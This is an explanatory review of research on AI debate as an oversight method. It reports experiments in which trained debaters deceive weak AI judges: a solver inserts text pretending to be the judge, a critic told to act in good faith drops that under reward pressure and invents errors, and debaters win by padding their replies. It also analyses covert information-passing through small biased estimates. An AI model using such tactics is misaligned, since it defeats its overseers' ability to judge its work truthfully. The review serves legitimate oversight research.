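Kenton and colleagues used much stronger models and a simpler debate. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both the solver and a critic that argued against the solver's answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

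Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into its solutions in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The New York team had forbidden GPT-4 to write lines for the judge, which made sense with human judges, but with an AI judge the same ban could hide a trick that a model readily learns in training.

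With a critic, the solver did not end up using this trick, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, whereas without a critic it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training on the correct answers produced a peak of 77.3%, which is 4.7 points above the peak without a critic. Debate closed 2.1 points of that gap, or about 45%.

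In one experiment, the reward for winning overrode the critic's instructions to act in good faith. The critic's usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic whose prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solver.

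Models didn't always keep following instructions to be dishonest either. When told to give wrong answers, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because that was an easier way to win. But a critic told to mislead a weak judge went on inventing errors because this kept working. Organisers therefore can't predict how a trained debater will behave from its instructions alone.

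Debate's success in this experiment depended on removing one of the critic's strategies. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Kenton and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for exceeding them. They think debaters will usually learn to manipulate the judge during training unless designers restrict them in some way.

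This limit can stay in the finished protocol, but it may prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Other changes were less successful. Debate did no better than training without a critic in preliminary runs that allowed draws or used a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver.

Another team, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), apparently because the model could otherwise solve most of the problems. The solutions improved, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Organisers who looked only at the quality of the solutions would have missed this.

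### Untrained debaters and AI judges

A test with untrained AI debaters can also mislead organisers about which safeguards matter. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rebuttals made almost no difference to the judge's verdicts on code and logic puzzles. Their critics had no debate training and were free to agree with the answer, so they had little reason to bluff. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped considerably when a trained critic faced a weak judge. The tasks and models also differed, but one plausible explanation is that rebuttals become useful only once critics have learned to deceive.

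Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of debaters and judges. They used macro-F1 to score how well judges recognised both correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they describe the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

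In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the critic seems to have made the judge do less of its own checking. The researchers sampled the judge's correct verdicts and found that it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it. A screening test given to the judge alone, like the one for human judges in 2020, wouldn't have predicted this.

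Debate may help human judges more than weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Listening to a single expert didn't help. Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

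The human result is encouraging but modest. By design, about half of the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Even after the debates, they were far below the OpenAI team's target of 90%.

The researchers also told each debater to argue consistently from a general position, to stop it from exploiting ambiguous language. They worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position and differ only in wording, which would be an artefact of asking a truthful model to lie. But a debater trained to win might use the same ambiguity to make a false claim sound true, and nobody measured how much the instruction affected the verdicts.

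The human debates have so far been a better guide to which tricks AI debaters will use than to how often those tricks will work. Both people and trained models quibbled about wording and misrepresented their opponents, but how often this worked varied greatly with the judge, the word limit and the number of rounds.

Obfuscated arguments remain the main uncertainty. The logical construction works for any debater, human or AI, who can find suitable statements, but none of these AI experiments tested whether debaters learn to use it. Elasky and colleagues think the problem doesn't directly apply to their format. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiments, the critic had one reply of at most 150 words, which left little room for a long chain of claims and objections.

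### Misleading a judge who reaches the right verdict

A debater may also have aims that the verdict doesn't reveal. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a nuclear power station is safe, and the judge correctly decides that it is. The winner could still have chosen true evidence that also made wind power look unreliable, leaving the judge with a slanted view of wind power.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this possibility in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. One debater reports a series of probabilities, and the judge rules against it only if a disputed estimate is wrong by more than a set amount. The debater can therefore shift each estimate slightly without losing. The direction of the shifts can convey information about a question that isn't under debate, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the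 number of rounds.

Holland and colleagues suggest checking several rounds together, so that small errors in the same direction become noticeable. This requires more work from the judge and limits only the strategy they studied. Their analysis measures how much information the debate contains about the other question, so it doesn't show that a human judge would notice the pattern or change their mind because of it.

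If judges can be influenced in this way, the protocol is flawed, but experiments with people would probably miss the flaw. Human debaters who are paid to win have no reason to promote a second conclusion, and organisers who score only the verdict would count the debate as a success. To test for the flaw, organisers could give some debaters a secret second goal, then ask the judges about related topics as well as the question under debate.
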